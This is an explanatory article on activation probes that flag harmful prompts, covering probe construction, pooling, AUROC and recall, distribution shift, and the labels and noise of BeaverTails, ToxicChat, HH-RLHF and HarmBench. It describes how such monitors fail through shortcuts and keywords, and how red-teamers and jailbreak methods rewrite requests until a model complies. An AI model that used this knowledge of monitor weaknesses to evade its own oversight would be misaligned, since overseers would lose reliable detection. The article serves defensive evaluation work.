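# Testing whether activation probes for harmful content generalise across BeaverTails, ToxicChat, HH-RLHF, HarmBench and similar datasets

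## What an activation probe is and what it means for one to generalise

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text. Researchers and AI companies train probes to detect harmful requests by giving each prompt a score, where a high score means the prompt is probably harmful. The prompts for training and testing often come from public safety datasets such as BeaverTails, ToxicChat, HH-RLHF and HarmBench, which different teams collected for different purposes. A probe generalises if it still separates harmful from harmless text on a dataset it was not trained on. Doing well on new prompts from the training datasets does not guarantee this. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports how well a probe ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probe got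 0.996 on new prompts from the training datasets but 0.912 on datasets absent from training.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running sum for each token the residual stream. An activation is the value of this sum at one layer for one token.

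Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 20 tokens produces 20 activations at each layer, or 640 in total. In chat models of this type, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt, so many probes use it.

### Building a probe

The simplest recipe has five steps.

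1. Collect prompts and give each a label: 1 for harmful, 0 for benign.
2. Run every prompt through the language model once. The model stays frozen, meaning that nobody changes its weights.
3. Pick a layer and store one vector per prompt, for example the activation of the last token. A thousand prompts through Llama-3.1-8B give a table of 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the table and the labels.
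5. Choose a threshold, the score above which the probe flags a prompt.

Logistic regression learns one weight per column and an offset. If x is the stored vector, w the list of weights and b the offset, then

score = w·x + b,

where w·x means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding up the products. A fixed S-shaped function turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and the fitting procedure adjusts w and b until harmful training prompts get probabilities near 1 and benign ones near 0. Two refinements are common. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, for instance, first rescales every column to the same mean and spread, so that no column dominates merely because its numbers are large, and adds a penalty that keeps the weights small.

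The points with score 0 form a flat boundary through the space of activations, and a prompt's score is its distance from that boundary multiplied by the length of w. With 4,096 columns and 1,000 prompts, some boundary almost always splits the training prompts perfectly, even with random labels. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the probe detects harmfulness. Many boundaries fit the training prompts equally well but classify other prompts differently.

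### The class-mean direction

Subtracting the average activation of the benign training prompts from the average activation of the harmful ones gives a direction without fitting a boundary.

class-mean direction = mean harmful activation − mean benign activation

A new prompt's score is its position along this direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed such probes in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of true and false statements, and called them "mass-mean" probes. They also pointed out that logistic regression can find a different direction even when the data contain nothing misleading.

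A small invented example with two-coordinate activations shows how. Harmful prompts start at +1 on the first coordinate and benign prompts at −1. Formality, which is unrelated to harm here, adds the same amount, between −3 and +3, to both coordinates. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the class-mean direction is (1, 0). Scores along this direction mix harm with formality. A very formal benign prompt scores −1 + 3 = 2, and a very informal harmful one scores 1 − 3 = −2. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second coordinate from the first. This cancels formality and separates the two classes perfectly.

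The fitted boundary therefore works better on data like the training data, but its score now depends on the second coordinate, which by itself carries no information about harm. Suppose all prompts in a new dataset lie 2 units higher on that coordinate because of their formatting. Every fitted score drops by 2, the harmful prompts land at −1, and a threshold of 0 misses all of them, while the class-mean scores don't change. A change along the first coordinate would hurt both. Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version of their probe, which adjusts the direction for how the training activations vary together and, under idealised conditions, coincides with logistic regression. They use the correction when test data come from the training dataset and the plain difference of means otherwise.

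### Pooling

A prompt has many tokens and needs one score. Pooling is the rule that gets from the many to the one. The usual rules, most of them in McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, are easiest to describe if each token first gets its own score w·x + b:

- Last token: keep only the final token's score.
- Mean: average the scores of all tokens.
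- Max: keep the highest score of any token.
- Max of rolling means: average over every run of, say, 40 consecutive tokens and keep the highest average.
- Exponential moving average: update a running average token by token, with recent tokens counting most, and keep its highest value.
- Softmax: take a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens weigh more.
- Attention: take a weighted average whose weights come from a second learned vector.
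- MultiMax: learn several scoring vectors, keep each one's highest token score and add these up.
- Suffix: append a question about whether the text is harmful, then use the last token of the question.

The choice matters most for long inputs. If 10 tokens in a text of 10,000 score +5 and the rest score −1, the max is +5, but the mean is about −0.99, almost the same as for a text with nothing harmful in it. Max pooling is therefore more sensitive, but it also tends to produce more false alarms, because a long benign text has many tokens and just one of them scoring high by mistake raises the max.

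### Why people use probes as monitors

A monitor checks requests to a deployed model and triggers a response, such as a refusal or a closer look, when it finds a harmful one. The obvious choice of monitor is another language model, but running one is expensive. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the inputs of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost.

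A probe adds little computation, because the model already computes the activations to write its answer and only the multiplication by w is new. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a mean-pooled probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 140 billion for running the model itself. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe can also serve as a first filter that passes doubtful prompts to a language model, in which case a false alarm uses some extra computation but goes unnoticed by users.

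### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

Ten invented prompts, four harmful and six benign, are enough to work through the measures by hand. The scores here are probabilities.

| Score | Label | The user asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | harmful | a forged prescription |
| 0.90 | harmful | a threatening letter to a neighbour |
| 0.80 | benign | the command that kills a Python process |
| 0.70 | harmful | a way to read a partner's messages in secret |
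| 0.55 | benign | the history of a famous bank robbery |
| 0.40 | harmful | arson advice in the form of a bedtime story |
| 0.30 | benign | the plot of a crime novel |
| 0.20 | benign | help with a tax form |
| 0.10 | benign | a soup recipe |
| 0.05 | benign | the translation of a greeting |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the top five prompts, three of which are harmful. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 2 of 6, or 33%. Lowering the threshold can increase these rates but never reduce them, and raising it has the opposite effect.

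AUROC removes the threshold from the question. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. The table holds 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt. The prompts at 0.95 and 0.90 each beat all six benign prompts, the one at 0.70 beats five, and the one at 0.40 beats four. That makes 21 pairs in the right order, and AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", the curve that appears when one plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals this probability.)

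Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the recall that remains once the threshold is high enough to flag at most 1% of benign prompts. With six benign prompts a single false alarm already means 17%, so the threshold must go up to 0.80, where the probe flags only the top two prompts. Recall is then 2 of 4, or 50%. (A test needs at least 100 benign prompts before a 1% limit permits even one mistake.)

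Recall at 1% can fall much more than AUROC. Raising the score of one benign prompt, the Python question, from 0.80 to 0.99 lowers AUROC from 0.875 to 19/24, about 0.79, but lowers recall at 1% from 50% to zero. Cunningham and colleagues therefore regard ordinary AUROC as an unreliable guide to performance at the low false-positive rates that matter for a monitor. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in a new dataset drops by the same amount, AUROC within that dataset stays the same, but the old threshold may miss every harmful prompt.

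Both AUROC and the false-positive rate need benign prompts, and some datasets have none. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) takes 400 harmful prompts and no benign ones from HarmBench, and ranks them against a common pool of benign prompts from other sources. An AUROC "on HarmBench" therefore depends partly on that pool. Harmful prompts are easier to separate from requests for soup recipes than from questions about killing a computer process.

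### In-distribution tests and held-out datasets

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same datasets the probe was trained on. For example, a researcher might split BeaverTails at random, train the probe on 70% and test it on the other 30%. The same people collected both parts in the same way and labelled them by the same rules.

A dataset is held out if none of its examples were used at any stage of developing the probe, including choosing a layer or tuning a threshold. If a researcher tries all 32 layers and keeps the one that does best on ToxicChat, ToxicChat is no longer held out. The same is true if they tune a threshold on it. Papers use the term differently. Fomin's "held-out test set" consists of new prompts from datasets already used in training, so it is an in-distribution test.

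For a monitor, the held-out result is usually the more relevant of the two, because the monitor's inputs will differ from its training data. Developers have to assemble that data before they know what users will send, and real examples of serious misuse are rare, so they often have a language model write the examples. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, trained on conversations written by GPT-4o. Users bring other topics, languages and formats, and some rephrase their requests to get past safeguards.

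### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between training and test data in how inputs and labels occur together. Here, x is the input, y is the label, p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is the share of harmful examples, and p(y | x) is the probability that a given input is labelled "harmful". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the three standard kinds of shift.

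In covariate shift, the inputs change while the labelling rule stays fixed, so p(x) differs but p(y | x) does not. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories, some above 900,000 tokens. A request for help with an attack is harmful however long the prompt is, but the activations around it may be unlike any in the training set. This can hurt a probe's performance because the probe only approximates the labelling rule in the region where its training prompts lay. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would be unaffected.

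Prior-probability shift is a change in the share of harmful examples, p(y), while the distribution of prompts within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues trained on roughly 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, but they assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. If a probe has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, about 99% of its flags are correct on a test set that is half harmful. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, then among a million requests the probe flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the benign ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC stay the same because each treats the two classes separately. This is why people who build monitors care so much about false-positive rates of 1% and below.

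The meaning of the label can also change between datasets, so that the same input x gets a different label y. This is called concept shift. In XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that Tsatsos uses for training, "unsafe" means that a well-calibrated model should refuse. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, and these include medical advice. If a parent asks how much paracetamol is safe for a toddler, the prompt is positive under the high-stakes label but negative under XSTest's, because no model should refuse it. No probe can classify that prompt correctly under both labels, so a low score across such a pair of datasets may reflect differences between the labelling rules more than any defect in the probe.

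Real pairs of datasets usually mix all three. They can also let a probe rely on shortcuts, which are features such as phrasing or format that predict the label in some datasets but aren't harmfulness itself. When every prompt in one training dataset is harmful and every prompt in another is benign, any feature that distinguishes the two datasets, even an email layout, predicts the label.

Researchers who look for shortcuts inside a probe often use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Each direction, or feature, ideally stands for one concept. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a feature that responds to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headers. Their classifier for bioweapons prompts had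 learned to treat this feature as a sign of harmlessness.

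## What BeaverTails, ToxicChat, HH-RLHF and HarmBench contain and what their labels mean

The labels in the four datasets apply to different things. BeaverTails annotators judged a question together with an answer to it, while ToxicChat annotators judged a user's message. In HH-RLHF, annotators picked which of two replies was more helpful or more harmful, but did not judge the request. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, which its creators wrote.

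Suppose a user asks how to get free books by hacking an online shop. BeaverTails can label this question "unsafe" with one answer and "safe" with another. In ToxicChat, the label would depend on whether the annotators found the message itself toxic. The question would have no harm label in the HH-RLHF comparisons, and in HarmBench it could appear only as harmful.

### BeaverTails

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the *BeaverTails* dataset at Peking University to help make chatbots safer. They started from more than 28,000 questions that other teams had written for red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Some came from the red-team conversations in HH-RLHF and the rest from Safety-Prompts. They kept only the opening question from each conversation and added context where a question was too short to make sense. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, then wrote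 several answers to each question, at a setting that makes its answers vary a lot. Prompts average about 14 words and answers about 61.

There are two versions.

| | 30k version | 330k version |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 30,207 | 333,963 |
| Distinct question-answer pairs | 30,207 | 99,734 |
| Distinct prompts | 7,774 | 16,851 |
| Annotators per pair | 1 | 3.34 on average |
| Labelled unsafe | 57.32% | 55.36% |

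The larger version contains far fewer distinct question-answer pairs than its name suggests, because most pairs have several rows, one for each annotator who judged them. On average, each pair appears about 3.3 times and each question about 20 times. After a random split by row, nearly every question in the test data will also be in the training data, often with the same answer.

BeaverTails annotators checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm. A pair is safe only if it is "risk-neutral" in all 14, meaning that the question and answer together don't promote harm. In a mild example from the annotators' instructions, someone asks whether drink-driving is illegal, and the model replies that it is, but that one should drive slowly when doing it. This pair is unsafe even though the question is harmless. Conversely, a good answer can neutralise a harmful question and make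 the pair safe. Factual mistakes count only if they concern safety, law or morality, so a confused account of a past election is labelled safe, but a one-sided opinion about a politician's supporters is labelled unsafe.

The 14 categories are:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
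- privacy violation
- drug abuse, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexually explicit and adult content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, laws and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A pair can belong to several categories. Hate speech and discrimination overlap most visibly, with a correlation of 0.408. Ji and colleagues show category frequencies only in pie charts, so anyone who needs counts has to compute them from the data, preferably per distinct prompt.

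A probe that reads only the prompt cannot match all the BeaverTails labels, because many prompts have both safe and unsafe answers, and the activations at the end of the prompt are identical in both cases. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) uses these prompts to build pairs of a bad answer and a better one. A "safe" label also doesn't mean that the prompt is harmless. In *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) used the prompts in the safe part of BeaverTails as the harmless counterpart to the unsafe ones. But the prompts in the safe part are red-team questions too, and in some cases only Alpaca's answer made the pair safe.

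The share of unsafe pairs also depends on the model that wrote the answers. Ji and colleagues gave 140 red-team prompts, ten per category, to four models. Alpaca-7B did badly, while human annotators, GPT-4 and a classifier trained on BeaverTails rated almost all of GPT-3.5's answers harmless. If GPT-3.5 had answered the BeaverTails questions instead of Alpaca, the dataset would have been mostly safe.

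More than 70 paid annotators labelled BeaverTails. The researchers checked at least 10% of the data in each batch and aimed for 90% agreement with their own judgement. For the first two weeks they rejected every batch. Annotators and researchers disagreed about what counts as a harmless reply to a harmful prompt, how far a wrong answer is harmful, and topics such as gun control. Agreement rose from between 60% and 70% to around 90% over two months, helped by the switch from one overall judgement to 14 yes-or-no questions. In the final 330k version, annotators agree with each other on the safe or unsafe label 81.68% of the time.

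### ToxicChat

ToxicChat (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the only one of the four made up of messages from ordinary users. The researchers took a random sample of messages that people had sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They kept the first message of each conversation and removed noise, personal information and the few messages that weren't in English. This left 10,166 messages, of which only 7.10%, about 720, are toxic.

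Another label marks jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content, often with text that looks harmless. They make up 1.75% of the data, or about 180 messages. There are no topic categories, so the labels don't show whether a toxic message is an insult, a sexual request or a request for help with a crime. According to Lin and colleagues, toxic messages are often phrased as friendly questions or instructions, whereas people on social media tend to state their views directly. To invent an example, a user might politely ask for a crude poem about a colleague's looks.

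Four of the ToxicChat researchers labelled a little over half of the messages by hand. They counted the rest as non-toxic because Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, gave them scores below about 0.04. In a trial on messages they had also labelled by hand, this rule missed 1 of 48 toxic ones. The rule covered 4,668 messages and the researchers labelled about 5,700, before a final clean-up removed about 190 in all.

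A tester therefore has to choose whether the benign class includes all the benign messages or only the human-labelled ones. The toxic share is 7% across all 10,166 messages and about 13% in the human-labelled part, which Lin and colleagues used for their evaluation. An existing detector scored the other benign messages as clearly harmless, so they are probably easy for a probe to classify too. Including them will tend to raise AUROC and lower the false-positive rate even if the probe is no better.

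The four annotators agreed on 96.11% of a trial set of 720 messages. Later, two of them labelled each message, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They also used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had missed.

Lin and colleagues tested how well detectors built for other text work on these messages. OpenAI's moderation service detected 11.7% of the toxic ones, and Perspective API, at its recommended threshold, detected 2.7%. The researchers also trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on six earlier toxicity datasets combined, most of which contain no messages from chatbot users. It detected 37% of toxic messages and 5% of jailbreaks. The same model trained on ToxicChat detected 69% and 84%, with fewer false alarms per correct flag. These are text classifiers, not probes, but the result shows that toxic text from other sources is a poor substitute for toxic messages to a chatbot.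 Adding Vicuna's reply to the input made almost no difference, which suggests that the label describes the user's message rather than the reply.

### HH-RLHF

Anthropic released HH-RLHF, whose name stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback", a method of training a model on people's judgements of its replies. The relevant parts are a large set of comparisons between replies and a smaller set of complete red-team conversations.

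*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the HH-RLHF comparisons were collected. Paid online workers in the United States chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the model gave two replies, the worker chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.

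HH-RLHF contains about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Nearly all of the harmlessness comparisons, 42,000, come from the team's first model, which had not yet been trained on these preferences. A conversation typically contains about four comparisons, and the later ones repeat everything said before, so there are far fewer independent conversations than rows.

Each comparison records which of two replies the worker judged more harmful, but not whether either was harmful in itself. Suppose the model answers the bank-robbery request twice. The worker would pick an insulting refusal as more harmful than a polite one, and a detailed plan as more harmful than a vague one. The less harmful reply is harmless in the first pair but not in the second, yet both pairs are labelled the same way. Bai and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the workers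 use their own intuitions. They dropped comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference, which removes near-ties but doesn't show whether either reply was acceptable.

The helpfulness conversations have no harm label either. Most are presumably harmless, because the workers were asking for help with ordinary tasks, but nobody checked. They also differ from the red-team conversations in topic and purpose, so a probe could separate the two sets by those differences instead of by harm.

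*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the red-team conversations. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 workers carried out 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with and without safety training. Most conversations have one to four turns. The team asked workers to be creative, stick to one topic per attack and avoid obvious profanity. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so a probe may learn their habits.

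After each conversation, the worker rated how successful the attack had been, from 0 to 4. By this measure, about 35% of attacks succeeded. The rating is closer to a harm label than a preference is, but it measures whether the model behaved badly. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions and the model refuses, the rating is 0, although a monitor should flag the request. Using low ratings as "benign" labels would therefore train a probe to classify harmful requests as harmless whenever the model resisted them.

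Only 1,000 conversations, about 3%, have topic labels. Reviewers could choose from 20 tags. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour and bullying, while child abuse, self-harm, terrorism and animal abuse were rarer. "Other" was also common, which suggests that no fixed list covers everything people try. Ganguli and colleagues found no requests for malicious code in the data. They also knew of successful attacks, missing from the data, in which the user asks the model to play an evil character. A good result on HH-RLHF is therefore not evidence that a probe detects either kind of attack.

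The datasets also overlap. The harmlessness comparisons and the red-team conversations come partly from the same sessions. BeaverTails took some of its questions from the red-team conversations, so a probe trained on BeaverTails has been trained on some of HH-RLHF's opening messages. HH-RLHF is therefore not strictly held out for that probe unless the tester first removes the shared questions.

### HarmBench

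Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* as a standard way to compare methods of attacking language models. It lists 510 behaviours, their term for things a model should refuse to do, and includes no benign examples. Several of the researchers wrote the behaviours by hand, guided by GPT-4's summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. They set aside 100 behaviours for development and kept 410 for testing.

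Each behaviour has two kinds of category. The semantic category is its topic, and there are seven: cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment and bullying, illegal activities, and general harm. The functional category is its form:

- 200 standard behaviours are single requests with nothing attached. Mazeika and colleagues modelled them on older lists of harmful requests.
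- 100 contextual behaviours come with a text that the request refers to. One has a profile of an invented voter, with her job and hobbies, and asks for a personal email persuading her that a party cheated in an election.
- 100 copyright behaviours ask the model to produce copyrighted text.
- 110 multimodal behaviours come with an image, so they are of no use for testing a probe on text alone.

Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, and asking for a passage from a novel has little in common with asking for help with a weapon. A probe that catches every standard and contextual behaviour but none of the copyright ones has a recall of 75%. The contextual behaviours are longer and more realistic, and much of their text is harmless. They are also harder to answer with a search engine, which matters because answering a request gives the user little if they could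 easily find the information themselves. One of the researchers spent ten minutes on Google with each of 20 behaviours from three datasets, and found the requested information for half of those from AdvBench, an older list, but for none of HarmBench's contextual behaviours.

Mazeika and colleagues also removed requests that many people would make for good reasons. Questions about how to insert DNA into a virus, for instance, come more often from students and researchers than from attackers. Most people would agree that a model should refuse the remaining requests, so the labels are cleaner. Removing the ambiguous requests also makes the test easier than real traffic, where a monitor has to deal with them. HarmBench has no figure for agreement between annotators, because the people who wrote the behaviours also judged them harmful.

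The prompt a model receives may differ from the HarmBench behaviour it is based on. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods, most of which rewrite a behaviour or add text to it until the model complies. One behaviour can thus produce many prompts, and a score "on HarmBench" may refer to the plain requests, the altered versions or even the responses. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests its model on prompts from ToxicChat, but on responses from HarmBench and BeaverTails. Its HarmBench results are therefore not comparable with those of a probe that reads only the request.

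### Agreement and label errors

The agreement figures above, which range from 82% for BeaverTails to 96% for ToxicChat, are hard to compare because the datasets differ in how often annotators would agree by chance. In ToxicChat's trial, 7.22% of messages were toxic. Two people who each marked that share as toxic at random would still agree on 87% of messages, because both would mark most of them non-toxic. In BeaverTails, where the classes are nearly equal in size, random labelling would give about 51% agreement.

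A standard correction is the kappa statistic:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A rough calculation from the published percentages, assuming they are averages over pairs of annotators, gives 0.71 for ToxicChat and 0.63 for BeaverTails. This gap is much smaller than the one between the raw percentages.

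Agreement is lower for HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues compared the workers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers on about 320 comparisons and found about 63% agreement, though they suspect the sample was harder than average. Chance alone gives 50% with two options, so kappa is only about 0.26. For the red-team conversations, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 attacks again. Kappa among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 4, and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

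Disagreement shows that labels are uncertain but not which ones are wrong. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, tried to find the wrong ones automatically. Their method turns each text into a vector and assumes that texts with similar vectors should have the same true label. It estimates the error rate from how often neighbouring texts have different labels, and flags labels that don't match their neighbours' as candidates for correction. Across 11 sets of labels, they found an average error rate of 6.16%.

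| Dataset | Labels that the method marked as wrong |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.46% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% |
| HH-RLHF, red-team conversations | 12.36% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness comparisons | 15.11% |

Some of the corrections are clearly right. In a BeaverTails exchange originally labelled "unsafe", someone asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the model replies that there is no legal way to do so. In an exchange from the red-team data originally labelled "harmful", a worker writes that they just need help coming up with a plan, and the assistant asks what they need help with.

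The percentages are estimates, since people did not verify all of the corrections. The method's assumption that similar texts should have the same label is also weakest on the most difficult examples in these datasets. Two BeaverTails pairs with the same question and slightly different answers have similar vectors but may rightly have different labels. The high figure for the harmlessness comparisons may also be a poor measure of worker carelessness. The comparisons contain no harm labels, so Zhu and colleagues used labels derived from preferences, which can easily mark the less harmful of two harmful replies as "harmless".

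Error rates of this size limit the score that any probe can reach. Suppose 7% of the labels in each class are wrong, at random, and a perfect probe gives every truly harmful text a higher score than every truly harmless one. Now draw one text labelled harmful and one labelled benign:

- In 86.5% of cases both labels are right, and the probe ranks the pair correctly.
- In 13% exactly one is wrong. The two texts are then really of the same kind, and the probe gets the order right half the time.
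- In 0.5% both are wrong, and the order is reversed.

AUROC is 86.5% + 6.5% = 0.93, although the probe makes no mistakes. With 15% wrong labels it would be 0.85.

Recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls far more. Of the texts labelled benign, 7% are harmful and get high scores. To flag only 1% of the benign class, the threshold has to be high enough to exclude six sevenths of these mislabelled texts. That threshold also excludes six sevenths of the correctly labelled harmful texts, so recall falls to about 13%. Real labelling errors lower recall less, because they tend to involve borderline texts, which don't get the highest scores. But anyone who reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate on these datasets should first read the highest-scoring "benign" examples, since some will be mislabelled harmful texts.

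Some teams replace the labels. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, considered the labels in public safety datasets potentially noisy or inconsistent and had a panel of language models score every prompt and response again. The models' scores were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.92 out of 1 on safety questions, but they could still be wrong because language models can share the same bias. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* also relabels its data, because its definition of harm differs from the one the original annotators used.

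### Repetition and alarming words

Label errors usually make a probe look worse than it is, but repeated texts can make it look better. BeaverTails repeats each question about 20 times, and HH-RLHF repeats the start of each conversation. These exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies are harder. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers used templates, such as asking for an insulting term, starting with a certain letter, for some group. Workers could produce many attacks with little effort by changing the group and the letter, and on one of the two platforms the pay per task encouraged this. A probe trained on some of these attacks will classify the others correctly even if it has learned nothing about insults in general.

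Red-team prompts also tend to contain words that mark them as malicious. Ji and colleagues tested Perspective API on questions together with their answers and found that it is highly sensitive to particular keywords. In the sexual content category, it flagged texts in which GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately, because the questions contained explicit words. It gave low scores to harmful answers about terrorism, animal abuse and drugs. On the questions alone, such a detector might look quite good for sexual content, since all the questions were malicious and the explicit words did predict that. A probe can rely on keywords in the same way, and detecting this requires testing it on harmless prompts that contain alarming words rather than on more red-team prompts.

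### Five other datasets

Probe studies often use these alongside the four:

- PKU-SafeRLHF has two answers to each prompt and a safe or unsafe label for each answer.
- XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that are alarming in their wording.
- OR-Bench is a large set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests.
- WildJailbreak contains synthetic harmful and benign requests, some direct and some in the style of a jailbreak.
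- AdvBench is a list of short, direct harmful instructions, and one of the models for HarmBench's standard behaviours.

### The four datasets compared

HH-RLHF has two rows because its two parts have different labels. The kappa values for BeaverTails, ToxicChat and the comparisons are the rough estimates from above.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | What the label describes | Size | Harmful share | Categories | Agreement |
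|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (330k) | Red-teamers, with answers by Alpaca-7B | A question with its answer | 99,734 pairs from 16,851 prompts | 55% of rows | 14 harm categories, which overlap | 82% (kappa about 0.63) |
| ToxicChat | Users of the Vicuna demo | A user's first message | 10,166 messages | 7%, or about 13% of the human-labelled part | None by topic, but a jailbreak label | 96% in a trial (kappa about 0.71) |
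| HH-RLHF, comparisons | Paid workers | Which of two replies is more helpful or more harmful | About 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | Undefined | None | 63% between workers and researchers (kappa about 0.26) |
| HH-RLHF, red-team conversations | 324 paid workers | How well the attack worked, from 0 to 4 | 38,961 conversations | About 35% successful | 20 tags, on 1,000 conversations | Kappa 0.32, or 0.49 for success against failure |
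| HarmBench | The researchers | A behaviour that a model should refuse | 510 behaviours, 400 of them text only | 100% | 7 semantic and 4 functional | No figure |

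## Build one test set from datasets with different labels

A test across several datasets needs one definition of "harmful" that applies to all of them. BeaverTails, ToxicChat, HH-RLHF and HarmBench label different things, so a tester has to convert their labels before comparing scores. Building the test set takes seven steps:

1. Decide what the probe should detect.
2. Choose the text it reads.
3. Convert each dataset's labels to the chosen definition.
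4. Add benign examples.
5. Remove duplicates.
6. Put all prompts into one format.
7. Split the data so that related examples stay together.

### The target and the text

The target could be harmful requests, harmful exchanges or high-stakes conversations. Ji and colleagues used a red-team prompt that asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The request is harmful whatever the model replies, but the exchange is harmful only if the reply helps. People could reasonably disagree about whether shoplifting is high-stakes.

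The text a probe needs depends on what it is meant to detect. A monitor for harmful requests can use the user's message alone and act before the model answers, while a monitor for harmful exchanges also needs the reply. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose the text separately for each behaviour they studied. For deception, their probes used only the assistant's reply, because the system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive and so revealed the label. For high-stakes conversations from HH-RLHF, the probes used every speaker's words, because any speaker can raise the stakes.

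The rest of this section mostly assumes a probe that reads the user's message and should detect harmful requests.

### The ceiling on prompt-only accuracy

Many BeaverTails questions have both safe and unsafe answers, so a probe that reads only the question cannot match all the labels. Suppose the shoplifting question has ten answers, six of them unsafe. Any classifier that reads only the question gives all ten the same prediction, so its accuracy on them is at most 60%, whatever activations it uses.

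In general, if u is the share of a question's answers that are unsafe, then

highest possible accuracy on that question = the larger of u and 1 − u.

The ceiling for a whole dataset is the average of these values, weighted by the number of answers. Here is an invented dataset of three questions:

| Question | Unsafe answers | Safe answers | Best verdict | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | unsafe | 10 |
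| B | 6 | 4 | unsafe | 6 |
| C | 1 | 9 | safe | 9 |

The best possible accuracy is 25/30, or 83%. The best possible AUROC is 0.91, which a probe reaches by ranking A above B above C. There are 17 × 13 = 221 pairs of one unsafe and one safe answer, and this ranking gets 200.5 of them right, counting each tie as half.

A tester can calculate both ceilings before training any probe. In the larger version of BeaverTails, several annotators judged each answer, so it is best to combine their votes first. Otherwise the calculation mixes disagreement between annotators with real differences between answers. An accuracy of 80% is close to the best possible if the ceiling is 83%, but leaves a lot of room for improvement if the ceiling is 100%.

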